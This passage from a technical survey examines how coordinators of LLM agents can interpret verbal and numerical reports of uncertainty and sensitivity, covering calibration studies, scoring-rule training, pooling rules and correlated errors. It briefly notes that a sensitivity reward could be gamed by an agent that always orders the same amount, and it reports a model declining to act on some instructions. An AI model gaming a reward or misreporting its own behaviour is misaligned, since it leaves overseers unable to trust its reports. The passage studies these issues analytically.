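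A large model's score for a sentence may also depend on whether the model treats the statement as true. In 2024, Belem and colleagues attached the same phrases to true and false trivia statements and asked models how certain the speaker was. The six best models gave values that averaged 7 points lower for false statements, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. Petridis and colleagues later presented phrases without statements, so their results don't show whether newer models still have this bias.

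The bias would make a wholesaler's agent count its own forecast twice. If the agent forecasts that a rise in demand is over, it may read a retailer's "possible" as 20% when the retailer meant 50%, then combine that 20% with its own low forecast. A lookup table avoids this because it gives "possible" the same value whatever the agent forecasts.

Another method that avoids asking a model for a score compares the agent's sentence with five reference sentences, one for each point on a scale from 1 to 5. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) introduced it for simulated consumer surveys, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses it to score how far agents agree with a statement. An embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, measures how close the agent's sentence is to each reference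 sentence.

To turn the five similarities into probabilities, the method subtracts the lowest from all of them and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the similarities are 0.80, 0.82, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.81. Subtracting 0.80 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, which gives probabilities of 0%, 15%, 46%, 31% and 8%, and an average rating of 3.3. The spread preserves some of the sentence's ambiguity, but it depends on small differences between the similarities, so the choice of reference sentences matters a lot.

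*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that similarity scoring was 29 percentage points more accurate when the reference sentences used everyday wording instead of formal wording. Across 69 test cases, similarity scoring gave the intended rating 65% to 77% of the time and came within one point at least 91% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o were more accurate when they assigned ratings directly, at 87% and 83%, but their ratings had about a quarter of the variance. The paper interprets this as false precision. Since the direct ratings were also more accurate, some of the extra variance in similarity scoring could be noise.

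None of these studies scored sensitivity reports. A coordinator could write reference sentences ranging from "I would order far fewer units" to "I would order far more", but these would give it a rating from 1 to 5, and it would still have to decide how many units each point represents.

### "Strongly", "somewhat" and "more than"

Words for the size of a response have no shared scale like the 0% to 100% used for probability phrases, and nobody appears to have published a tested table that converts them into sensitivities. The nearest study, *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026), tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 acts on ten intensity words. The model received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and set the share of working time for innovation.

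The ten words produced only five typical results. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to a share of 50%, so an agent's choice among them would have made no difference to this reader. "Moderately" led to 45%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%.

When the instruction also gave the current share, the starting point usually mattered more than the word. From 0% or 5%, the stronger words produced results about 40 points higher than the weaker ones. From 75%, all ten words led to 80%. At 89%, the model made a change in 28 of 30 runs with "drastically" but in only one with "dramatically", because it usually declined to act on the latter. A table with one number per word could not reproduce this behaviour.

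Tabach tested one model on one task and had no human comparison, so people might treat these words just as loosely. A sensitivity report also works in the opposite direction from the experiment, because the agent has a tendency to act and must choose a word for it. But a coordinator that reads "somewhat more" faces the same task as Claude Haiku did, and may not know the sender's starting point.

Rankings are even less precise. "Price matters more than timing" is true of an agent that weights price at 51% and timing at 49%, and of one that weights them at 95% and 5%. Suppose one supplier is one step cheaper and another is two steps faster, and both agents use the same steps. The first agent scores the cheaper supplier 51 and the faster one 98, so it chooses the faster one. The second agent scores them 95 and 10, so it chooses the cheaper one.

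If the coordinator assumes a 75/25 split, halfway between the extremes, it will predict that both agents will choose the cheaper supplier and be wrong about the first. More reports of the same kind don't narrow the range. Even if a hundred agents say that price matters more, their average weight on price could be anything above 50%. Petridis and colleagues note a similar problem with comparisons of probability, where "more likely" could describe a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%. They leave this problem to future work.

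### Giving the agent a form to fill in

A coordinator can avoid interpreting phrases by making agents answer in a fixed format. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) had GPT-5 fill in an influence matrix, a grid that records how strongly each factor affects every other. For each pair, the model gives a strength from 0 to 3 and a direction, which is +1 if the second factor rises when the first rises and −1 if it falls. A strength of 0 means no effect, and 3 means that even small changes in the first factor cause large changes in the second.

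For each factor, a program then adds up the row to get its total influence on the others, and the column to get their total influence on it. The program compares both totals with the averages and assigns the factor one of four roles. For example, an "active" factor has above-average influence on the others but is not influenced more than average.

Pehlke and Jansen ran the process 100 times on a case about shipping clothes from Shanghai to Scandinavia and compared the results with a human study. On average, GPT-5 produced counterparts to 55.5% of the 26 factors in the human study. Matched factors had the same role 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four roles. Because the cut-offs are averages, a small change in the ratings can move a factor into another role. For example, if the average row total is 20.5, changing one rating from 1 to 2 can turn a factor with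 a total of 20 into an active one.

The form makes every judgement easy to inspect, but its numbers are still close to intensity words. Adding them treats one rating of 3 as equal to three ratings of 1, but the definitions don't support this. The ratings also describe how GPT-5 thinks a shipping system works, rather than how its own decisions would change.

Agents could instead report sensitivity on a form with numerical fields for current demand, the current order, the order if demand were 10% higher, and the range over which the answer holds. A coordinator could calculate the slope from these numbers without interpreting any words. The slope's accuracy would depend on the numbers the agent wrote down.

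## How reliable are the numbers that models state themselves?

An agent that fills in a numerical form still has to come up with the numbers. Nearly all research on such numbers concerns stated confidence, the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is of an answer. Confidence is convenient to study because each answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can check the figure without running the model again.

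People's numbers are often rough too. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people treat multiples of five as round, so a speaker can usually say 50 when the number is 52, but saying 52 when it is 50 can seem misleading. A program that reads "95" from a model doesn't allow for this kind of rounding.

### Calibration, discrimination and scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between stated numbers and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it marks 90% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence:

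calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets seven right, then states 60% confidence in each of ten others and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 10 points.

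Discrimination is how well stated numbers rank cases, whatever their absolute level. The usual measure is the AUROC, which was also used to judge tables of phrases. Suppose a model states 90% and 70% confidence in its two right answers, and 80% and 60% in its two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

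A model can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. If it states 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong, its AUROC is perfect but its calibration is poor. A coordinator with past data could correct the second model's numbers, but no correction to the first model's numbers would separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

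A scoring rule compares each stated number with what happened. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The rule is proper, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is 70%, the model's expected score is 0.21 when it states 0.7, 0.25 when it states 0.9, and 0.30 when it states 1. The absolute error, |q − a|, is not proper. It rewards exaggeration, with expected scores of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.30 for the same three statements.

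### Clustering on round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer 3,136 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty). The researchers also tried other scales, including one from 0 to 20:

| Model | Most common number | How often | Right when giving it | Calibration error, 0–100 | Calibration error, 0–20 |
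|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 8 points | 5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 11 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 13 points | 11 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 13 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 15 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 17 points | 15 points |

On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed absolute certainty in about two thirds of cases, and about one in five of those answers were wrong.

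Dai and Wang also measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of the stated numbers. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and 101 equally common numbers would have 6.66 bits. Dai and Wang report entropies from 0.95 bits for Gemini to 1.88 bits for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures look too low, because a model that gives its most common number 68.4% of the time and one of its three most common numbers 92.1% of the time must have an entropy of at least 1.37 bits. But the true figures are probably still far below 6.66 bits.

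The 0–20 scale did best in their tests, which measured metacognitive efficiency. This is roughly how much of the available information about correctness the stated confidence captures, with 1 meaning all of it. All seven models in this comparison (the six above and Llama 3 8B) scored higher with 0–20 than with 0–100, but the gains were modest. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Qwen3-30B from 0.62 to 0.68. A 0–5 scale was too coarse. One possible reason 0–20 did better than 0–100 is that a model that answers in multiples of five on a 0–100 scale already uses at most 21 levels, the same number a 0–20 scale offers.

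The calibration gain in the table is less convincing. When most answers share two or three numbers, the calibration error depends heavily on where the bins begin and end. When Dai and Wang used bins that each held the same number of answers, GPT-5.2's error on the general-knowledge questions was 5.1 points with the 0–100 scale and 4.8 with the 0–20 scale, so most of the gain disappeared.

Models strongly favored round numbers even on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of answers were multiples of five, compared with about 20% if every number were equally common. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's answers fell clearly outside the range.

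On a scale where 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models kept answering near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered only 3.1% of the available range. A program would convert an answer of 90 to 75% confidence, because 90 is three quarters of the way from 60 to 100, but the model may have answered as if the scale ran from 0 to 100. A coordinator that designs its own scale therefore can't rely on agents to adapt to it.

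### Small models that are nearly always certain

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, preregistered the predictions and analysis, then tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more in 91.7% of their usable answers, although several were right only 59% to 76% of the time. Two models never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. All seven failed Cacioli's test of whether the numbers carried enough information to be usable.

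The models' stated numbers had AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68, which is better than guessing, but the ranking depended on the few answers that were not near the maximum. A coordinator would gain little from this ranking because most of the answers would look the same.

Cacioli also had the models choose among ten verbal categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The published prompt asked for a rating of "the answer above" without first asking for an answer, so the prompt may have caused the drop, rather than verbal categories in general.

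The results cover small models, one type of question and very simple prompts. When Cacioli averaged over all seven models, stated confidence was still somewhat lower for harder questions, so the models seem to have had some information about difficulty that rarely affected any individual confidence rating.

### Where the number comes from

A model could work out its confidence when asked, or it could form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for retrieval, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They copied the model's internal state at the line break just after one answer and inserted it at the line break after the answer to a different question. The model's stated confidence rose when the copied state came from a question on which it had been confident and fell when the state came from one on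 which it had been unsure, although the question and answer in front of it had not changed. Similar swaps one token (a word or part of a word) later had no such effect.

Stated confidence does not seem to just reflect token probabilities, which is a rival explanation. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the answer it writes also has one. Six measures based on these probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the internal state after the answer explained 38%. In Cacioli's small models, token probabilities barely predicted the stated number.

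Neither stated confidence nor token probability is always the better guide to whether an answer is right. Kim and Kang (2026) compared the two in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using five open models and four sets of questions. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. The token probabilities of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.57 when the researchers calculated them after the bare question, but 0.76 when they used the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the choice of prompt clearly changed which signal ranked the answers better.

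Some models contain better information about their accuracy than they state. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for a direction in a model's internal state (a weighted combination of its values) that tracked how often the model solved a given problem. In one Qwen model, this direction correlated at .80 with accuracy. A separate direction tracked the confidence the model stated, and the two were almost at right angles, so moving along one barely changed the other.

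Miao and Ungar then used the first direction to estimate accuracy and adjusted the model's internal state until its stated confidence matched the estimate. On maths problems, the calibration error fell from 15 to 4 points for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that the stated confidence of the models it covers works more like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible than like a graded estimate. But stated numbers can also rank cases well while being too high. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts that a model marked 93% were right only 70% of the time. An estimate from the model's internal state had about half the calibration error of the stated numbers but almost the same AUROC, about 0.76.

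Reading or adjusting an internal state requires access to the model itself. An agent's owner may have that access, but a coordinator that receives messages from other firms' agents usually won't.

### What makes the numbers better

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce extreme answers a little. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked two OpenAI models for the probability that a statement was true. When the models reasoned first, the weight they put on 0% and 100% fell from 13% to 9% for one and from 18% to 11% for the other.

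Miao and Ungar report that when a model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply, its internal directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed. They call this reasoning contamination. But their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the result doesn't show that reasoning first makes the rating worse.

Averaging several reports reduces random variation but not an error that all the reports share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each of 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about its own habits, repeated 30 times. The answers were highly consistent, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only .09. Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40.

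Researchers can instead measure a model's confidence by how often it gives the same answer, which requires running each question several times. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes training Gemma 3 4B to state this frequency directly. The preregistered attempt failed, and only a version devised afterwards succeeded.

Jhang tried a method that needs only one reply, in which the model lists five estimates and gives each a weight. Across 15 set-ups, which included newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, this reduced the share of answers at 0% or 100% by 7 to 39 percentage points. But in most set-ups it also made the probability move less when new evidence arrived, by up to 14 points. For an agent reporting its sensitivity, this could be a worse problem than the extreme answers.

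A coordinator could recalibrate the stated numbers using past data, for example by replacing Gemini's 100 with 79%, the accuracy Dai and Wang observed. But the right replacement depends on the subject, since answers that Gemini rated 100 were 83% accurate on general knowledge and 75% accurate on common misconceptions. Recalibration also can't separate answers that have the same number, so it would help little with Cacioli's models.

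**Training with a scoring rule.** Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer stated with 80% confidence gets a reward of 0.96, a wrong one stated with 80% confidence gets −0.64, and a wrong one stated with 10% confidence gets −0.01. A model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the probability p that this answer is right. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), which equals p², whereas a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets 0.

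This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get a higher reward.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, and with a separate model that learned to estimate whether the trained model's answers were right. All of these models learned from questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs:

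| Method | Calibration error, same task | AUROC, same task | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training plus a separate estimator | 7 points | 0.66 | 24 points | 0.58 |
| Scoring-rule reward | 3 points | 0.69 | 21 points | 0.68 |

The scoring-rule reward lowered accuracy on the original task by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On new tasks, however, the model's stated numbers were still off by 21 points on average.

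In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) had the model rate its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. Their reward penalises a mismatch between the two ratings when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. For Qwen3-8B, trained on maths and tested on other subjects, the calibration error was 48 points after ordinary training, 22 with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 17 with Lee and Lee's.

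Accuracy can fall more than it did in the original experiment. For a version of Llama 8B, maths accuracy was 59% after ordinary training, 52% with the earlier reward and 57% with the new one. Better calibration also didn't always improve discrimination. After training with the new reward, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of only 0.54 on unfamiliar subjects.

Other researchers have arrived at similar training targets in different ways. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by averaging over users who need different levels of confidence before acting on an answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier-type penalty to the probabilities a model assigns to the confidence values it could state.

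### From confidence to sensitivity

No published study appears to have asked agents for slopes or elasticities and compared them with measured ones. The nearest test is probably the benchmark from Zeng and colleagues, which includes questions about how often a model's output would have some feature, or how likely an edit is to change it. In one example, chosen to illustrate a failure, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call any of a list of standard functions, but the code did so in one of five runs. Like sensitivity reports, these questions concern a model's own behaviour, but the answers are probabilities rather than rates of change.

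Other studies measure how much a model's estimates move without asking the model to predict the movement. Jhang obtained probabilities before and after a new piece of evidence in separate conversations. The probabilities moved in the expected direction in all 15 set-ups, by 16 to 29 points on average, but Jhang had no standard for how far they should have moved. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares observed changes with those that probability theory implies, and finds a closer match in larger models. But its measure is a correlation, which can't show whether the changes are the right size.

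Proper scoring rules also work for stated responses. If a coordinator scores a stated response by its squared distance from the measured one, an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true average response. But each test takes at least two runs, and the measurements are noisy. Suppose again that the true average response is 15 units and single orders have a standard deviation of 10. With one run per condition, the expected penalty is 200 for an agent that states 15 and 225 for one that states 20, a difference that is hard to learn from. With 30 runs per condition, the penalties are about 7 and 32. Confidence scores are noisy too, but every answer with a known solution provides an outcome to score against without extra runs.

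Training an agent on this score alone would also create a bad incentive, because an agent that always orders 100 units can report a sensitivity of zero and be exactly right. The reward would need another term for ordering well, as Damani and colleagues needed one for correct answers. Balancing the two terms would be harder here because a slope, unlike a probability, has no fixed upper limit, so a single large error could outweigh everything else.

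Rounding can distort a slope more than a confidence figure, because a slope depends on the difference between two numbers. Suppose an agent reports its current order and the order it would place if demand rose from 100 to 110 units, rounding both to the nearest five. If the true orders are 121 and 122, it writes 120 twice, so its reported response is zero. If they are 122 and 123, it writes 120 and 125, which makes its response five times too large. A true response of 13 units would come out as 10 or 15, a much smaller relative error. Models may round orders less than they round confidence, especially if they calculate the orders, but nobody seems to have checked.

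Limits on a scale cause a similar problem. If an agent already puts its chance of changing supplier at 100% when the price is $11, it can't report that it would be more likely to change at $12. An agent that says 95% at both prices may have a sensitivity that its numbers don't show.

Asking about a larger change makes rounding matter less. If demand rose by 50% instead of 10%, a proportional response would be five times as large, while the possible rounding error would stay the same. But the response may not be proportional. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions about whether to act, and their answers depended on the sign of an evidence score but not its size. If an agent's order jumps by 30 units when demand passes 108, the slope is 3 between demands of 100 and 110, but only 1 between 100 and 130. Both slopes are correct, but a supplier can't work out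 where the jump is from either one.

When the response is proportional, software can do the arithmetic. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) measures how models' estimates of a food's energy change with its weight. The correct elasticity is 1, so the estimate should double when the weight doubles, but a model with an elasticity of 0.7 would raise it by only 62%. The study's alternative is to ask the model for the energy in 100 grams and have a program multiply by the weight, which makes the elasticity exactly 1. Similarly, if an agent's orders are proportional to demand, a coordinator could ask how many units it orders per unit of demand. Any error in the stated rate would then affect every forecast.

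## What happens when many reports are combined by a numerical rule?

A coordinator can get a misleading total even if every agent reports its sensitivity accurately. Before adding reports, it has to check that they all refer to the same condition, size of change, baseline and units.

### What must match before reports can be added

Suppose a wholesaler receives three reports from its retailers:

- "15 more units if demand rises 10%"
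- "One more case if demand rises 5%"
- "20 fewer units if your price rises 10%"

If a case holds 12 units and the second retailer's response is proportional, that retailer would order 24 more units after a 10% rise in demand. The first two reports then add up to 39 more units. The third is about price, so it doesn't belong in this total. Even if price and demand rose together, the wholesaler would still need to know how the third retailer responds to demand.

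Baselines matter because an agent's sensitivity depends on its situation. If one retailer answered for an empty warehouse and another for a full one, the sum of their answers may correspond to a situation that never occurs.

Elasticities are dimensionless, but a simple average of them can still be wrong. Suppose a wholesaler supplies two retailers. One orders 120 units and has an elasticity of 1.25, and the other orders 600 and has an elasticity of 0.5. After a 10% rise in demand, they order 15 and 30 more units, which is 6.25% of their combined 720. Their combined elasticity is therefore 0.625, while the simple average is 0.875. To get 0.625, the wholesaler has to weight each elasticity by the size of that retailer's order before the rise.

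Whether to add or average the reports depends on what the numbers describe. If three retailers would order 15, 10 and 5 more units, the wholesaler needs the sum, 30. If 15, 10 and 5 are instead three agents' forecasts of one retailer's extra order, the wholesaler needs something like the average, 10, because all three estimate the same quantity. A missing report matters more for a sum. Without the first retailer's report, the total falls by half, so the wholesaler has to estimate the missing number.

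### Five rules applied to the same reports

Suppose three agents estimate the chance that a customer will switch suppliers if the price rises to $12. They report 50%, 60% and 99%. The first agent's past squared errors have been half as large as the others', so a coordinator that weights reports by reliability gives that agent's report double weight.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, or linear pool | Average the probabilities | 70% |
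| Reliability-weighted mean | Average them, counting the first twice | 65% |
| Median | Take the middle probability | 60% |
| Logarithmic pool | Average the log-odds and convert back | 84% |
| Multiplied odds | Multiply the odds and convert back | 99% |

The rules differ mainly in how they treat the 99%. If the third agent had said 99.99%, the mean would still be 70% and the median 60%, but the logarithmic pool would rise from 84% to 96%. If it had said 100%, the logarithmic pool would be 100% whatever the other two agents said. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes the same sensitivity for probabilities near zero. This is a practical problem with models like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which claimed certainty in about two thirds of its answers in the confidence tests described earlier. A coordinator could limit the effect by treating anything above 95% as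 95%, which would bring the logarithmic pool down to 75%.

Ignoring extreme reports can also lose important information. If only the third agent knows that the customer has already signed with a rival, the median discards the only report that reflects this. No rule can identify this case from the three probabilities alone. Chu and Shen distinguish this kind of loss, which is inherent in probability reports, from agents' mistakes in using evidence.

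According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), the right rule for combining reports depends on how they arose. Averaging is correct when each report holds under a different reading of the situation and only one reading can be true. Multiplying odds is correct when the agents have independent evidence and all started from a probability of 50%. The logarithmic pool is correct when the agents repeat the same evidence, among other cases.

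The combined estimate can depend heavily on the agents' starting probability. Suppose customers in this market change supplier 10% of the time, and two agents start from that rate and each reach 30% using independent evidence that roughly quadruples the odds. Applying both pieces of evidence to the original 10% gives 62%. Averaging the reports gives 30%, and multiplying their odds without correcting for the starting probability gives 16%.

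Probabilities can also describe separate events. If one retailer has a 30% chance of placing a rush order and another has an 80% chance, a wholesaler may want to know the chance of receiving at least one. That chance is 86% if the two decisions are independent, but could be from 80% to 100% depending on how the decisions are related.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for combining the predictions of 70 language-model forecasters about real events. The researchers fitted weights to half of the questions and tested them on the rest. Across 1,121 pairs of forecasters, linear pooling with fitted weights did at least as well as both members of the pair 96% of the time, compared with 66% for a simple mean. Fitting weights also raised the figure for logarithmic pooling from 61% to 91%. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, so some of the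 gain could come from correcting forecasts that were too high overall, although the researchers found that recalibrating single models didn't generally explain it.

These results favour learning weights when a coordinator has a record of outcomes. For sensitivity reports, those outcomes would have to be measured responses, which take more effort to collect.

The Ripple Effect Protocol's coordinate-wise median, which treats each number in a proposal separately, can give a useless result. Suppose a company has one spare truck and three agents each want it on a different route. Their proposals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For each route, two of the three agents propose zero, so the median is (0, 0, 0) and the truck stays in the depot, which no agent proposed. The mean assigns a third of a truck to each route, which is impractical but adds up to one truck.

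The same thing can happen to sensitivities. If one agent responds only to price, another only to delivery time and a third only to quality, the coordinate-wise median is zero for all three, as if the group responded to nothing. A safer rule here is to choose the actual proposal with the smallest total distance to the others. In the truck example all three proposals tie, but any of them would use the truck.

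### Twenty reports can be worth two

Averaging helps because errors in different directions cancel, so it helps less when agents make the same errors. Suppose n reports each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of c. The variance of their average is:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)c] / n

The average of m independent reports would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally informative:

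m = n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

If c is 0.5, 20 reports are worth 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/c, so even a million reports would be worth less than two. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers to one question. The formula assumes all reports are equally reliable and equally correlated. It also leaves out any constant bias, which averaging more reports would not reduce.

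Shared error also makes sums less accurate. Suppose 20 retailers each report that they would order 15 more units, with a typical error of 5. If their errors are independent, the total of 300 has a typical error of about 22 units. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 72 units, or nearly a quarter of the total.

Measured correlations between different models' errors are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that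 the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time.

Agreement between these models was weaker evidence than it looked. All nine agreed on about a third of the questions and were wrong on 9% of those, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Using models from different companies did little to help, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason first raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

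Adding more judges doesn't seem to add many independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes on three tasks of this type. The number was somewhat higher, between 2.3 and 3.8, when the goal was to reproduce the whole spread of human answers instead of picking the majority answer. A coordinator therefore can't assume that the number of independent votes measured for one purpose will hold for another.

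Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that agreement could come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

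Forecasts appear to overlap even more. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. But Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so the errors include luck that nobody could have predicted. If three forecasters give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors have a correlation of 1, although none has made a mistake. The 0.77 therefore probably overstates how much the models misjudged things in the same way.

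A less accurate model can be worth including if its errors are different. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use a standard identity for the mean of several forecasts:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

If two agents forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their average squared error is 0.10 and their average squared distance from the mean is 0.01. The mean, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09, the difference between those two numbers. In tests on 113 questions, the best team of five forecasts included Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own. Replacing it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, whereas replacing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. With so few questions, the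 exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

Nobody appears to have measured how correlated the errors in sensitivity reports are. Errors might be less correlated when agents describe their own behaviour than when they answer the same question. But if a model tends to overstate how strongly it responds, every retailer that uses it is likely to do the same, and the wholesaler's total will be too high however many retailers it has.

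### Small errors grow under feedback

Retailers sometimes order more because they see others ordering more and fear a shortage. Suppose each extra unit ordered across the market leads retailers to order b more units in the next round. An initial increase of one unit then leads to b more units, then b², and so on. If b is below 1, the total is:

1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b)

If the true value of b is 0.8 but the retailers report 0.6, a coordinator predicts 2.5 units for each initial unit, when the true total is 5. The reports are too low by a quarter, but the prediction is too low by half. The damage depends on how close b is to 1. In the following table, the report is always 0.1 too low:

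| True b | True total | Predicted total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 50% |

The problem is hard to notice early. After one round of extra orders, the coordinator that believed b was 0.6 expects a total of 1.6 units and sees 1.8. This gap is small enough to mistake for ordinary variation, particularly when agents' orders vary from run to run. If b is 1 or more, the orders grow until something such as a shortage of stock or money stops them.

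The order of the calculations also matters. If two agents estimate the same b as 0.7 and 0.9, averaging the estimates first gives 0.8 and a total of 5. Converting each estimate to a total first gives 3.3 and 10, which average 6.7. Even when errors in b are equally likely to be high or low, they don't cancel in the totals, because an overestimate changes the total more than an underestimate of the same size.

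### When a report comes back

A report can return to its sender through other agents' reports. Suppose agent A tells B and C to expect 10 extra units. Both raise their forecasts by 10 and tell D, which adds the two reports and prepares for 20. If D then tells A, D's report seems to confirm A's original estimate, and A may raise it further. Researchers call this data incest, a term that *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) traces to earlier work on agents that reuse each other's reports.

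Chopra and colleagues' update formula for the Ripple Effect Protocol combines neighbours' reports without tracking where their content came from. Each report depends on the sender's coordination variables, which include what its neighbours reported in earlier rounds. An agent's signal could therefore return to it two rounds later.

Double counting is easy to prevent when agents report on their own behaviour. Each retailer is the only source for its own response, so a coordinator can attach the retailer's identity to the report and count it once. Double counting is harder to prevent with shared estimates, because two agents' evidence may partly overlap.

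Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such overlapping reports are worth. In their simulation, a source issues three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. If all three agree, they are worth 3 independent reports when their errors are independent, 1.7 when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 when the correlation is 0.6, and 1 when the reports are exact copies. The formula for averages gives slightly higher values of 1.9 and 1.4 for correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

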